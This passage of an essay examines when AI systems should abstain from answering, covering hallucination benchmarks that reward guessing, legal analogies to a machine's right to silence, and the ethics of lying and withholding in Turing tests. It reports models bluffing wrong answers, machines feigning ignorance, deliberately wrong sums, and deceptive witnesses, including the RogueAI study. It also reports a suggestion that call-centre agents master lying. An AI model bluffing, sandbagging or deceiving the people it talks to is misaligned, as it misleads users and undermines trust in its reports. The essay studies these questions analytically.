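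### When it pays to abstain

Whether to abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed a scoring rule that makes this penalty explicit. The examiner picks a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

If the machine thinks its answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

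*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering beats abstaining when its expected score is more than zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* turns this condition into *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Expanding both sides and cancelling −*pt* leaves *p* > *t*, so the machine should answer only when its confidence is above the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A machine that is 80 per cent confident can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70 per cent it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at this threshold as 2, apparently by mistake, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

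Most tests of language models set the threshold at zero. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess that might be right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine worked this way. They compare the models to students who bluff in exams. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

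Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions without guessing. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets ten right by luck and scores 70. A developer who picks models by their scores will pick the second. With a threshold of 0.75, each mistake would lose three points, so the second model's 30 mistakes would bring its score down to −20, while the first would still score 60.

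Kalai and colleagues also trace wrong answers to the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would help it. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the team expects the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but right-or-wrong grading works against this. The team published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

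Some school examinations in India and the United States have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to do the same and to state the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions. This would also make a good test of selective silence. A machine that can judge its own confidence should answer fewer questions as the penalty rises, whereas one that works from a list of forbidden topics would decline the same questions whatever the penalty.

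### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does penalise mistakes. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 factual questions. The models had no search tools and were told that abstaining was better than being wrong, so they should answer only if confident. A right answer earned a point, a wrong answer lost one, and abstentions and partly right answers scored zero. This is the rule above with a threshold of 0.5, although the instructions did not include a number.

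Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Warwick and Shah's silent machine would therefore have beaten most of these 2025 language models. None of the 36 came close to abstaining on everything, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42 per cent of the questions.

The company also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. The rest are abstentions and partly right answers. By autumn 2026 the company had a revised set of 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The table compares three models with an imaginary one that always abstains. The rates and overall scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), which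 also gives the share of right answers for the two Gemini models. The other numbers are approximate and were calculated from these with the 2025 formulas.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
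| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also had a rate of 50 per cent. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 per cent for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol. When GPT-6.2 Astra didn't get a question right, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. These figures don't mean that most of the models' answers were wrong, and GPT-6.2 Astra gave more right answers than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2.

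Under right-or-wrong grading, Claude Opus 5.5 would beat Gemini 4 Carbon by 65 points to 58. Deducting one point per mistake would reverse their order. At a threshold of 0.9, where each mistake loses nine points, Gemini 4 Argon would lead because it makes the fewest mistakes. The models might have behaved differently if their instructions had stated that penalty, but the example shows why Kalai and colleagues say that no single model can be best when the threshold is unstated.

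A low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a machine knows when to abstain, since a machine that is always silent has a perfect one. The two Gemini models are more impressive because they also answered about half the questions or more correctly. In the overall ranking of models by Artificial Analysis (2026), correct answers on AA-Omniscience count for 10 per cent and a low hallucination rate counts separately for 5 per cent. A machine that always abstained would get the full 5 per cent, so a small version of Warwick and Shah's loophole remains.

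The rate also counts bluffs and honest mistakes alike. A model that was confident of a false answer would raise it as much as one that made something up, though Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a tendency to guess.

A model that is good at other tasks may still guess when it does not know the answer. In 2025, GPT-5 tied for the most right answers, with 39 per cent, but had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. The smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16 per cent right but had a hallucination rate of 26 per cent. Jackson and colleagues found that a model's overall score on the company's intelligence index did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. Selective abstention is therefore evidence of one particular ability, recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, which even a very capable machine can lack.

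### Not knowing and not telling

A machine that abstains doesn't know the answer or isn't sure of it, while the imaginary witness who is touchy about its age presumably knows and won't tell. A refusal alone doesn't show whether the answer is unknown or withheld. The AA-Omniscience grader has a single category for questions that a model did not attempt, so a model that knew a fact about a poison but refused to give it for safety reasons would presumably get the same zero as a model that didn't know it.

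A stated reason for declining helps only if the judge believes it. Turing's witness declined to write a sonnet, saying it never could write poetry, but a machine that wrote excellent sonnets could have typed the same sentence. Turing expected machines to get sums wrong on purpose, and a machine that can do that can also pretend not to know an answer.

The scoring rule suggests a way to partly check why a witness declined. The judge can tell the witness that wrong answers will no longer be penalized and ask for its best guess. A witness that declined only because it was unsure should now guess, while one that objects to the question should still refuse. If a witness still won't guess its own age, ignorance is probably not the reason. The judge learns less from a guess, because a witness that wanted to hide its age could deliberately give a wrong one.

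## Whether a machine could claim a right to silence

A witness with a right to decline to answer could fairly object to losing a game for using that right. Warwick and Shah take the idea from American law, where someone who "takes the fifth" refuses to answer because the truth might expose them to prosecution. They say they extend this protection to "itself", so that it covers machines in a Turing test. They don't argue that machines deserve it, and may have meant the phrase only as a figure of speech. The comparison is worth testing because the legal right is narrower than its popular name suggests.

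### The wrong clause

Warwick and Shah quote the wrong one of the Fifth Amendment's several protections. They write that the machine invokes the words "No person shall be held to answer", and a footnote gives more of the sentence, which is about serious crimes and grand juries. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether the evidence justifies a criminal charge. To be "held to answer" is to be made to face such a charge, so the clause is about starting a prosecution, not answering questions. The reference article *Right Against Self-Incrimination* also notes that someone who pleads the Fifth "is not insisting on grand jury indictment".

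The relevant clause comes later in the Amendment and bars the government from forcing anyone to be "a witness against himself" in a criminal case. Warwick and Shah paraphrase it later in their paper, so the slip does little harm to their argument. The clause's exact wording matters more for the analogy, because it sets conditions a machine would have to meet.

### What the clause requires

The first condition is compulsion. According to Justia's *Self-Incrimination*, an annotated guide to the clause, this traditionally meant a legal duty to speak, with prison for those who refused. The threat of losing a public job or a licence to practise law can also count as compulsion. But the Supreme Court ruled that moving a prisoner to a maximum security unit, where he had fewer privileges and harsher conditions, did not compel him to incriminate himself. A machine that refuses a question in a Turing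 test risks losing a point. Turing wrote that the player "must answer" but set no penalty for refusing.

The clause also protects only testimony, which means communicating a fact or belief. Police may make a suspect stand in a line-up, say particular words or give samples of blood and handwriting. Testimony and physical evidence can be hard to tell apart. In *Pennsylvania v. Muniz* (1990), police asked a man arrested for drunk driving what the date of his sixth birthday was, and he said he didn't know. The Supreme Court treated this answer as testimony, because its content suggested a confused mind, but treated his slurred speech as physical evidence.

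Turing test judges use both what a witness says and how it says it as evidence. A witness can reveal that it is a machine by saying that it never had a childhood, or by typing at an inhuman speed. A right to silence modelled on the legal one would cover only the first kind of evidence, so a judge could still make the machine copy out a dictated sentence and study its typing.

The testimony must also be incriminating, which means that it could lead to criminal punishment and not just disgrace. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Salinas v. Texas* (2013), three justices repeated an earlier ruling that nobody may use the privilege to avoid testimony "that he simply would prefer not to give". This rules out Warwick and Shah's imaginary witness, who is only sensitive about its age. Admitting to being a machine wouldn't be incriminating either, because being one isn't a crime. A witness would have more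 to fear in the film *Blade Runner*, where police officers question suspected androids and kill those they identify.

If being identified as a machine counted as a conviction, the right to silence would cover too much. As Justia explains, the right extends to any answer that would supply a link in the chain of evidence, and a court may reject a claim only if it is "perfectly clear" that the answer could not incriminate. Almost any answer in a Turing test might help to expose a machine, including a correct sum or a stiff remark about the weather. The machine could therefore decline every question, which would make the test impossible.

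Finally, the right belongs to individual human beings. American law treats a corporation as a person for many purposes, but a corporation can't claim this right. A law that made AI systems legal persons would therefore not automatically give it to them. A company that ran a chatbot also couldn't withhold the chat logs on the ground that they incriminated the company.

### The reasons for the right

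A machine that fails these conditions might still deserve a similar right if the reasons for the existing one applied to it. The U.S. Supreme Court gave a well-known list of those reasons in *Murphy v. Waterfront Commission* (1964). Witnesses in that case refused to answer questions about a work stoppage at the piers in Hoboken, New Jersey. They had immunity from prosecution under state law but feared federal charges. The Court held that a state could compel their answers only if federal prosecutors could not use them.

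The list begins with "the cruel trilemma of self-accusation, perjury or contempt". A guilty person who must testify under oath can confess, commit a new crime by lying, or refuse and be punished for contempt of court. A machine in a Turing test can also admit what it is, lie or refuse. But it is supposed to lie in the game, and it loses at most a point by refusing, so its choice is only tactical.

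The legal text *Is the Privilege a Good Idea?* reports the objection that the trilemma argument helps only the guilty, since an innocent defendant can tell the truth. The game has the same asymmetry, because a human witness asked "Are you human?" can truthfully say yes.

Another reason on the Court's list is respect for each person's "private enclave". Human witnesses have private lives, and organisers should let them withhold their surnames and medical histories, even though nobody would prosecute them for the answers. But a programmer made up the age of Warwick and Shah's imaginary machine as part of a character, so asking for it invades nobody's privacy.

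Defenders of the privilege also appeal to mental privacy, dignity and autonomy. A machine could claim these only if it had a mind of the right kind. If it refused on these grounds to play the game, it would assume much of what its makers hoped the game would show.

The Court added that the privilege is often "a protection to the innocent". Justia reports that the Court now appears to have abandoned this reason, although Seidmann and Stein's argument about innocent suspects gives it some support. In a Turing test, the party who needs this protection is the human whom a judge might mistake for a machine, because in this analogy a machine under the same suspicion is guilty.

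Warwick and Shah's complaint that the machine has to condemn itself is closest to another reason on the list, that the government should "shoulder the entire load" in its contest with the individual. But that principle restrains a state that can imprison people, while a Turing test judge is usually a volunteer typing questions.

A defender of the machine could reply that the absence of a government doesn't by itself rule out the privilege. John Henry Wigmore's treatise on evidence, in its 1961 edition, argued that the privilege exists to regulate the relationship between a government and the people it governs, and should not apply outside it. In a footnote to *Murphy*, the Court answered that it would not do to "assign one isolated policy to the privilege" and then withhold the privilege wherever that policy didn't apply. But most of the other reasons for the privilege don't apply to the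 machine either. One that might is the Court's fear of "inhumane treatment and abuses", which would matter if the machine could suffer.

### Having to claim the right

A person who has a right to silence may still have to claim it. *Berghuis v. Thompkins*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision edited by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, describes the interrogation of Van Chester Thompkins, a murder suspect. Police told him that he had the right to remain silent, and he said very little for two hours and 45 minutes. A detective then asked whether he prayed for forgiveness for the shooting, and he said "Yes".

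The Court voted five to four to let prosecutors use this answer. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a suspect who wants to invoke the right must do so unambiguously, and that Thompkins had not done this by staying quiet. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that suspects would now have to speak to claim a right to silence. She thought that police who were unsure could ask, "Do you want to talk to us?"

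By Kennedy's standard, a machine doesn't claim a right to silence by leaving the screen blank, however long it does so, and the judge may keep asking questions. It would meet the standard by typing "I take the fifth" or "I don't want to talk". The follow-up question Sotomayor suggested is less useful in a Turing test than in a police station, because a witness cut off by a breakdown can't answer that either.

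Genovevo Salinas, the defendant in *Salinas*, was not under arrest when he went voluntarily to a Houston police station and answered most of an officer's questions. When the officer asked whether his shotgun would match shells from a murder scene, he looked at the floor, bit his lip and said nothing. The prosecutor later told the jury that an innocent person would have denied it.

Five justices upheld the conviction, for two reasons. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for three of them that Salinas had not expressly claimed the privilege. His silence was "insolubly ambiguous", since people also fall silent because they are embarrassed, are protecting someone or are trying to think of a good lie. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, thought the claim would have failed even if Salinas had invoked the privilege, because a prosecutor's comment on silence does not compel anyone to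 testify.

Alito's explanations for silence could also apply to a blank screen, as could a technical fault such as a loose cable. Alito reasoned that only Salinas knew why he had gone quiet, so it was up to him to say why, and the prosecution could use his silence if he didn't. Warwick and Shah instead give the machine a point because the judge can't tell why it is silent. Typing "I take the fifth" would meet Alito's objection, but on Thomas's view the judge could still hold the refusal against the machine.

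Alito accepted some exceptions, but he tied them to official compulsion, which the Turing test doesn't have. One of them would otherwise seem to help a silent machine. Witnesses may use the privilege without announcing it if the announcement would itself incriminate them. The Court had excused members of the Communist Party from completing a registration form for this reason. In a Turing test, the human has little to fear from the truth, so "I take the fifth" might suggest that the speaker is a machine, unless the judge took it for a joke. A machine that stayed silent would avoid that risk.

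### What others may infer from silence

An adverse inference treats a person's silence as evidence against them. American prosecutors may not ask a jury to draw one from a defendant's decision not to testify at a criminal trial, but courts in civil cases may draw one even when the person has validly claimed the privilege against self-incrimination. A Turing test is more like a civil case in that nobody faces prison.

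The rules are also looser for silence before an arrest. The defendant in *Jenkins v. Anderson*, a 1980 U.S. Supreme Court case, had killed a man and waited two weeks before turning himself in. At trial he said he had acted in self-defence. The Court allowed the prosecutor to challenge this story by pointing out that the defendant hadn't reported any attack at the time. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the common law had counted silence as an admission only "in circumstances naturally calling for a response".

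Marshall's test is useful for a chat. "Good day" naturally calls for a response, so a blank there is strange. A response is much less expected when the judge asks "How old are you?" for the fifth time, especially after the witness has refused to say. The judge could reasonably give more weight to Cleverbot's blank after "Good day" than to the touchy witness's last one. A witness that opened with "I take the fifth" would have explained its later blanks, but the judge might still wonder why anyone would answer a greeting that way.

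The Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 allows broader inferences from silence in England and Wales. Suspects may still refuse to answer police questions. But if they later rely in court on a fact they could reasonably have been expected to mention when questioned, the jury may draw "such inferences as appear proper". Jurors may also draw inferences when a defendant doesn't testify, unless the defendant's physical or mental condition makes testifying undesirable. The Act does not allow a conviction on such an inference alone.

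The rule about late explanations would fit a machine well if it sent blanks for four minutes and then described a childhood in detail, because a judge could suspect that it had needed the time to make one up. If the screen stayed blank to the end, the rule about not testifying would be the closer match, since the machine would have offered no late story. Saying "I take the fifth" would not prevent the inference, because the Act lets people stay silent but also lets jurors hold their silence against them.

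The ban on convicting from silence alone would help a silent machine most in a two-party test, where the judge has no other evidence. In a three-party test, the judge can also use the conversation with the other witness.

Under an older English procedure, when a defendant did not enter a plea, a jury decided whether they were "mute of malice", meaning that they could speak but chose not to, or mute "by visitation of God", meaning that they couldn't. Courts once had defendants who were mute of malice pressed under heavy weights until they pleaded or died. From 1772 the law treated their refusal as a conviction, and from 1827 the court could enter a plea of not guilty for them, which led to an ordinary trial.

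Such cases are now very rare. In 2023 a jury in Oxford found that a self-represented defendant was mute of malice and convicted him the next day. The judge said he had not seen this in a 40-year career.

The judge of a blank screen faces the same question as a jury deciding why a defendant is mute, but the jury can hear doctors and other witnesses, and the judge sees only the screen. The test's organisers could investigate by checking the server logs. Brother Jerome, whose replies were probably lost in transmission, would count as mute by visitation of God. A program written to send nothing fits neither that category nor "mute of malice" well, because it could never reply and someone else chose its silence. A machine that typed "I take the fifth" would show that the connection worked, though it might be unable to type anything else.

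### Equal treatment with the human witness

Even without a legal right to silence, a machine might be entitled to decline a question because the human witness can. Warwick and Shah would hold human and machine witnesses to the same rules on silence. Volunteers in experiments can normally skip a question or withdraw, so the machine must have the same freedom for the comparison to work.

Organisers can let the machine decline to answer without believing that it deserves this freedom. They would give a chess computer as much time on the clock as its opponent to make the contest fair. Permission to refuse doesn't give the machine the human's reasons for refusing, such as privacy.

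Equal treatment also doesn't protect a machine from being penalised for declining to answer. If judges may mark down a human who won't say where they grew up, they may mark down a machine for the same refusal. If organisers would replace a volunteer who typed nothing for five minutes, they could disqualify a machine that did the same.

### A permission written into the rules

Organisers could also give witnesses an explicit right to decline. For example, each witness might receive 12 questions and be allowed to type "pass" twice. The judge would know that a pass was deliberate, which isn't clear from a blank reply. A witness would still have to answer 10 questions, so a machine couldn't get through the game by refusing everything.

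The organisers could tell judges not to count a refusal to answer against a witness, but they couldn't check whether the judges obeyed. Requiring every witness to decline exactly two questions would be more reliable. Judges would then learn nothing from the number of refusals, although they might still learn something from which questions a witness declined.

Under these rules, it would be unfair for a machine to lose a game for using its two passes. But its right to pass, like a chess player's right to castle, would exist only within the game, and the organisers could remove it before the next contest.

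### Interests of its own

Only the remaining ground would mean that people owed it to the machine itself to respect its refusal. This ground requires the machine to have moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have moral status in the near future. In their view, a system might have it by being conscious, and so able to suffer, or by being an agent with goals of its own in a strong enough sense to matter morally. They did not claim that existing systems met either standard, but they thought companies should start assessing those systems.

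Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in a 2025 essay that there was no evidence that current AI systems were conscious. He wanted companies to avoid building systems that merely seemed conscious, because he worried that they would lead people to campaign for AI rights.

It is hard to settle the dispute by asking the machines. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has pointed out that language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including descriptions of feelings, so they can produce the usual signs of feeling whether or not they feel anything. The problem is worse in a Turing test because the machine has been told to imitate a person, and a good imitation would say "Please stop, this is upsetting" to a cruel judge.

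Despite this uncertainty, Anthropic gave its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability, in August 2025, to end conversations in its consumer chat service when users were persistently harmful or abusive. The company said it was "highly uncertain" about the models' moral status but wanted to take precautions that were easy to take in case their welfare mattered. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had tended to avoid harmful tasks and had shown what the company called apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content. In simulations where it could end such conversations, it often did.

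The model should leave a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic told it not to leave when users might be at risk of harming themselves or others. After it leaves, the user can immediately start a new conversation, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

One objection is that there is nobody to protect. The linguist Emily Bender, among others, argues that language models produce text with no mind behind it, and on that view the apparent distress is only more text. Birch welcomed the debate that Anthropic's decision started, but he warned that the decision might persuade some users that the character they were talking to was real. Even if a model did have interests, nobody knows whether ending a conversation would serve them, and an abusive user can open another one within seconds.

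These objections weaken the case that the models benefit, but Anthropic's argument requires only a small chance that they do, provided that ending a conversation also does little harm. The harm to an abusive user is slight. Wrongly ending a conversation with someone in distress could do much more harm, so the exception for people at risk is important.

Even if Anthropic was right, a permission to leave differs from a right against self-incrimination because it protects the model from how a user treats it, whatever the model's answers would reveal. A model can say that it is an AI and then leave because the user is abusive. In court, the Fifth Amendment lets a witness refuse even a polite question if the answer could be incriminating, but the witness usually has to stay and hear the next one.

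The nearest legal parallel is the right of suspects in custody to cut off questioning, which Thompkins could have invoked. Invoking it ends the conversation, but the right exists to protect people from being pressed into confessing.

In a Turing test, a permission like Anthropic's might let a machine leave a judge who spent five minutes insulting it. It would not entitle the machine to refuse the question "Are you a machine?", which is not abusive and is the point of the game. Asking someone's age five times is tiresome, but it is probably not abuse either. The judge could still give a verdict after the machine left.

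## Whether declining to answer is honest

Suppose the judge asks a machine, "Are you a machine?" The machine can say yes and probably lose, say no and stay in the game, or say it would rather not answer. A guilty witness under oath faces a similar choice, though the machine risks no punishment. Declining seems to let the machine keep playing without lying.

A machine can hint broadly at what it is and still pass as human. In Warwick and Shah's *Intelligent Agents*, a judge at Bletchley Park in 2012 asks a machine the old riddle about what is black and white and read all over. The machine replies that it has no true sense of colour and is "only able to see the RGB values", the numbers that computers use to store colours. It then tells a joke that it says is going round "robotic circles". Nobody had asked the machine directly what it was, and the judge was certain that it was human, perhaps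 because it seemed to be joking.

### Lying, deceiving and withholding

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of lying. The most widely accepted one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is that to lie is to make a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending that person to believe it's true. On this definition, a witness can't lie by saying nothing, because lying requires making a statement.

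Silence can be a lie when it has an agreed meaning. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror named Eric Luis Meza neither spoke nor raised his hand in response to questions. The court treated this as a negative answer, and he was found guilty of perjury. If the organisers of a Turing test announced that a blank reply to "Are you a machine?" would count as "no", a machine could lie by leaving the reply blank.

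Deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief. It doesn't require a statement, so people can deceive by wearing a wedding ring when they aren't married, or by keeping quiet. Unlike a lie, deception has to succeed. If a machine denies being a machine and the judge doesn't believe it, the machine has lied, on the traditional definition of lying, but it hasn't deceived the judge.

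To withhold information is to keep it back without causing a false belief. Some philosophers still count this as deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that people can deceive by omission, including by merely allowing someone to go on without a true belief. By that standard, a witness who won't say whether it is a machine deceives the judge, but so does a human who won't give a surname.

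The usual objection is that being ignorant differs from being mistaken, as not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from thinking it is Riga. Chisholm and Feehan conceded that Augustine and Aquinas did not describe hiding the truth as deception. The philosopher Joseph Ellin offered a more useful criterion. In the excerpts in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, withholding counts as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion.

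The table applies these distinctions to a machine's possible replies.

| Reply to "Are you a machine?" | Believed false? | Meant to cause a false belief? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | no | no | honest answer |
| "No" | yes | yes | lie, on the traditional definition |
| "I'd rather not say" | no | not necessarily | withholding |
| "Do I sound like one?" | no | usually | evasion, often an attempt to deceive |
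| nothing, in the hope of passing for a sulking person | no | yes | attempt to deceive |

Jennifer Lackey would put the refusal closer to the other attempts to deceive. She argues that intending to conceal information is enough to be deceptive, even if the speaker does not expect anyone to believe something false. But it seems odd to call a witness deceptive for saying "I'd rather not say", since it is telling the judge that it is keeping the answer secret.

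All these definitions assume a speaker with beliefs and intentions, and a machine may have neither. Gonçalves (2024) denies in *Passed the Turing Test* that passing the test shows that a language model is capable of "conscious impersonation and deception". The moral question remains, because people can lie through a device, for instance by typing false answers into a cash machine. A programmer who scripts "No, I'm human" may be lying to the judge in the same way. Nobody scripts a language model's individual replies, but somebody has usually told it to pose as a person.

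### Opting out in the open

The British philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treated conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect each other to follow certain maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, avoid saying what they believe to be false, keep to the point and be clear. Grice listed ways of failing to follow a maxim. A speaker may quietly violate one, which is liable to mislead the listener. A speaker may also opt out by making it plain that they are unwilling to cooperate as the maxim requires, as in Grice's example, "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed."

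Someone who opts out gives the listener less than they asked for, but lets them know that something is missing, so the listener can ask someone else or draw their own conclusions. If the speaker quietly violates a maxim instead, the listener is left relying on an answer that they shouldn't trust.

Real replies can both deceive and openly decline to say more. Warwick and Shah's article on human-machine communication includes a transcript in which the judge took a machine for a human. When the judge asks whether it lives with anyone, the machine replies, "Yes I do. But better ask something else." The second sentence openly discourages further questions, but the first is made up.

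Silence can also be a way of opting out, since Grice allowed a speaker to let their unwillingness become plain without stating it. The imaginary witness who is touchy about its age makes its unwillingness plain by refusing in words before it stops replying. A witness that is silent from the start has not done so. Grice noted that people in a shared activity normally expect it to continue until both are willing to stop: "You do not just shove off or start doing something else."

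One way to tell an open refusal from a deceptive silence is to ask whether the tactic would still work if the judge knew what the witness was doing. A witness who says "I'd rather not say" can keep a secret even when the judge knows there is one. A silence designed to look like a network fault works only while the judge mistakes its cause.

Warwick and Shah's silent machine is harder to classify, because a judge who is unsure what the witness is has no false belief about it. If the judge has no more specific suspicion, the machine has kept them ignorant without deceiving them. If its designer hoped the judge would blame the cable for the silence, and the judge does, the designer has deceived the judge about the cable.

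Grice's account can apply to a game whose players want opposite things, because he allowed for conflicting ultimate aims. Two people may cooperate to fix a car even though each plans to drive off in it and leave the other behind. Likewise, a judge and a machine can cooperate in a conversation while wanting different outcomes.

### Whether a denial in the game is a lie

Because the judge in a Turing test knows that a witness may be pretending to be human, a machine that says "No, I'm human" is lying under some definitions of lying but not others.

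On the traditional definition of lying, the judge's awareness of the risk of being deceived makes no difference, because the machine's side still wants the judge to believe a false statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius held that a lie, strictly speaking, violates the listener's right to judge freely, and that someone who has expressly consented to hear untruths has given up that right. A volunteer judge has arguably given that consent. Critics object that definitions like this are too lax because they excuse some falsehoods by not counting them as lies.

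Chisholm and Feehan reach a similar result without using consent. For them, a lie is an insincere assertion, and a speaker asserts something only if they think the listener is justified in taking them to be sincere. In an example from Kant, a thief grabs someone by the throat and demands to know where the money is. Chisholm and Feehan say that a victim who answers "I have no money" is not lying, because the victim doesn't think the thief is justified in expecting the truth. A judge who knows that one of two witnesses is an impostor also has little justification for taking either witness's word about which one is the impostor.

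Thomas Carson offers the closest comparison. He holds that a statement is a lie only if the speaker warrants, or implicitly guarantees, its truth. He imagines two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits and expect each other to do the same. When one says "That is the highest I can go", neither treats it as a guarantee, so on Carson's account it isn't a lie. Roy Sorensen disagrees. He defines lying as asserting what one doesn't believe, and calls a negotiator's false claim a bald-faced lie.

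Carson's account fits the game better, because liars are usually blamed for betraying trust, and a judge who has agreed to hunt for an impostor hasn't offered the witnesses that kind of trust. So the denial may not be a lie, but it is still an attempt to deceive, since deception requires neither an assertion nor a guarantee. A poker player who bluffs also tries to cause a false belief, but we don't blame the player, because everyone at the table agreed to a game that allows bluffing.

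That agreement has limits. A judge who consents to false answers about a witness's childhood hasn't consented to one about whether the building is on fire, and someone who doesn't know they are in a test hasn't consented to any false answers.

### Whether the test rewards deception

A machine does well in Turing's game by getting interrogators to mistake it for a human, so critics say the test encourages developers to build machines that fool people. Gonçalves lists this first among six common criticisms of the test and argues that all six come largely from Weizenbaum's reinterpretation of it.

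Gonçalves argues that Weizenbaum's 1962 article, "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", was part of a different project from Turing's. Turing asked whether a machine could learn to play the imitation game well, and expected the work to take about fifty years. Weizenbaum wanted to find out whether people would attribute intelligence to a very simple program with scripted replies, and he had his main result within four years. Gonçalves writes that deception in Turing's test served "merely as a playful means to an end".

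This is a good defence of Turing's motives but a weaker one of the test, because the charge is about what the scoring rewards. A judge's mistake counts the same whether the machine learned to converse over many years or a programmer found a simple trick. Gonçalves would exclude such tricks before the game begins, but organisers would then have to examine how the machine was built, which the game doesn't require.

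Gonçalves also keeps deception in the game. In *Passed the Turing Test* he calls the machine's role "the deceiver". He writes that the "child machines" Turing imagined, which people would raise and teach like children, would naturally learn to deceive an observer when necessary, for example when they had to prove their intelligence. On his reading, Turing objected to machines that deceived with easy tricks, not to deception as such.

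The scoring also favours a denial over an open refusal, because most people would answer with a denial. A developer who cares only about the score will therefore choose the denial.

### Lies in practical tests

Warwick and Shah (2014), in *Effects of lying in practical Turing tests*, studied how lying and truth-telling by human and machine witnesses affected judges at Bletchley Park on 23 June 2012. The event had 180 tests, with 30 judges, 25 human witnesses and five machines. Warwick and Shah explain that the humans could make things up, as long as they didn't give away personal details. They therefore didn't have to help the judge the way the woman in Turing's original game does.

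In one conversation, the judge asked whether the witness was following the European football championship. The witness said yes and added, "I am Cristiano Ronaldo." The judge correctly decided that the witness was human, and Warwick and Shah think the humour probably convinced the judge. In another conversation, the human witness who claimed to have no name also said they had never been to Bletchley Park, although they were there at the time.

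Warwick and Shah present both as examples of lying, but neither clearly fits the traditional definition. The witness who claimed to be a famous footballer presumably didn't expect anyone to believe it. Warwick and Shah acknowledge that the other witness may have understood the question to be about earlier visits. If so, that witness may have thought the answer was true. They include the "unintentional lie" among their types of lying, but most philosophers would call that a mistake.

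A machine in the same tests gave a better example of a false statement that worked. It told the judge that there was Wi-Fi "here in the pub", and when the judge asked which pub, it replied that it was "just down the pub". The judge later wrote that it sounded "suspiciously human" and decided that it was human. But the machine also made a joke from Monty Python, so the pub may not have been what persuaded the judge. These transcripts illustrate how judges react to falsehoods, but they can't show whether witnesses who lie generally do better than witnesses who refuse to answer.

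Warwick and Shah also suggest applying their findings outside the game, in call centres. They list lying, along with humour and misunderstanding, among the aspects of language an artificial agent would need to master to keep customers "loyal, happy and trusting", though they also ask whether we always want such agents to talk like humans. A customer who rings about a broken cooker hasn't agreed to play an imitation game, so the defence based on the judge's consent doesn't apply.

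### Honest people with secrets

A witness can be honest without answering every question. Turing thought the woman in his game would probably do best by telling the truth, but he was describing how she could help the judge. If she declined to give her weight, she would be less helpful but just as honest.

A recent variant of the test has honest characters who keep secrets. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), a player questions two language models about a fictional crime and then chooses one to shut down. The player knows that both are machines and that exactly one is allowed to deceive, though it doesn't have to. The other must always answer truthfully.

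In one scenario, about stolen bank passwords, the truthful character has an innocent but embarrassing alibi and reveals it only if the player presses. In another, the truthful character has to protect sensitive information. A player who assumed that honest witnesses tell everything would suspect the wrong character.

In practice, though, unforthcoming answers were a clue to dishonesty. During a three-day public trial in Italian, the deceptive model tended to give shorter, more hedged and less helpful answers. A simple rule based on such signs identified it 75.6 per cent of the time, while human players were right 56.6 per cent of the time, only a little better than guessing. An honest witness keeping something private may therefore look dishonest to a careful judge, so it has a reason to say plainly that it is withholding something.

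### Refusing so as not to lie

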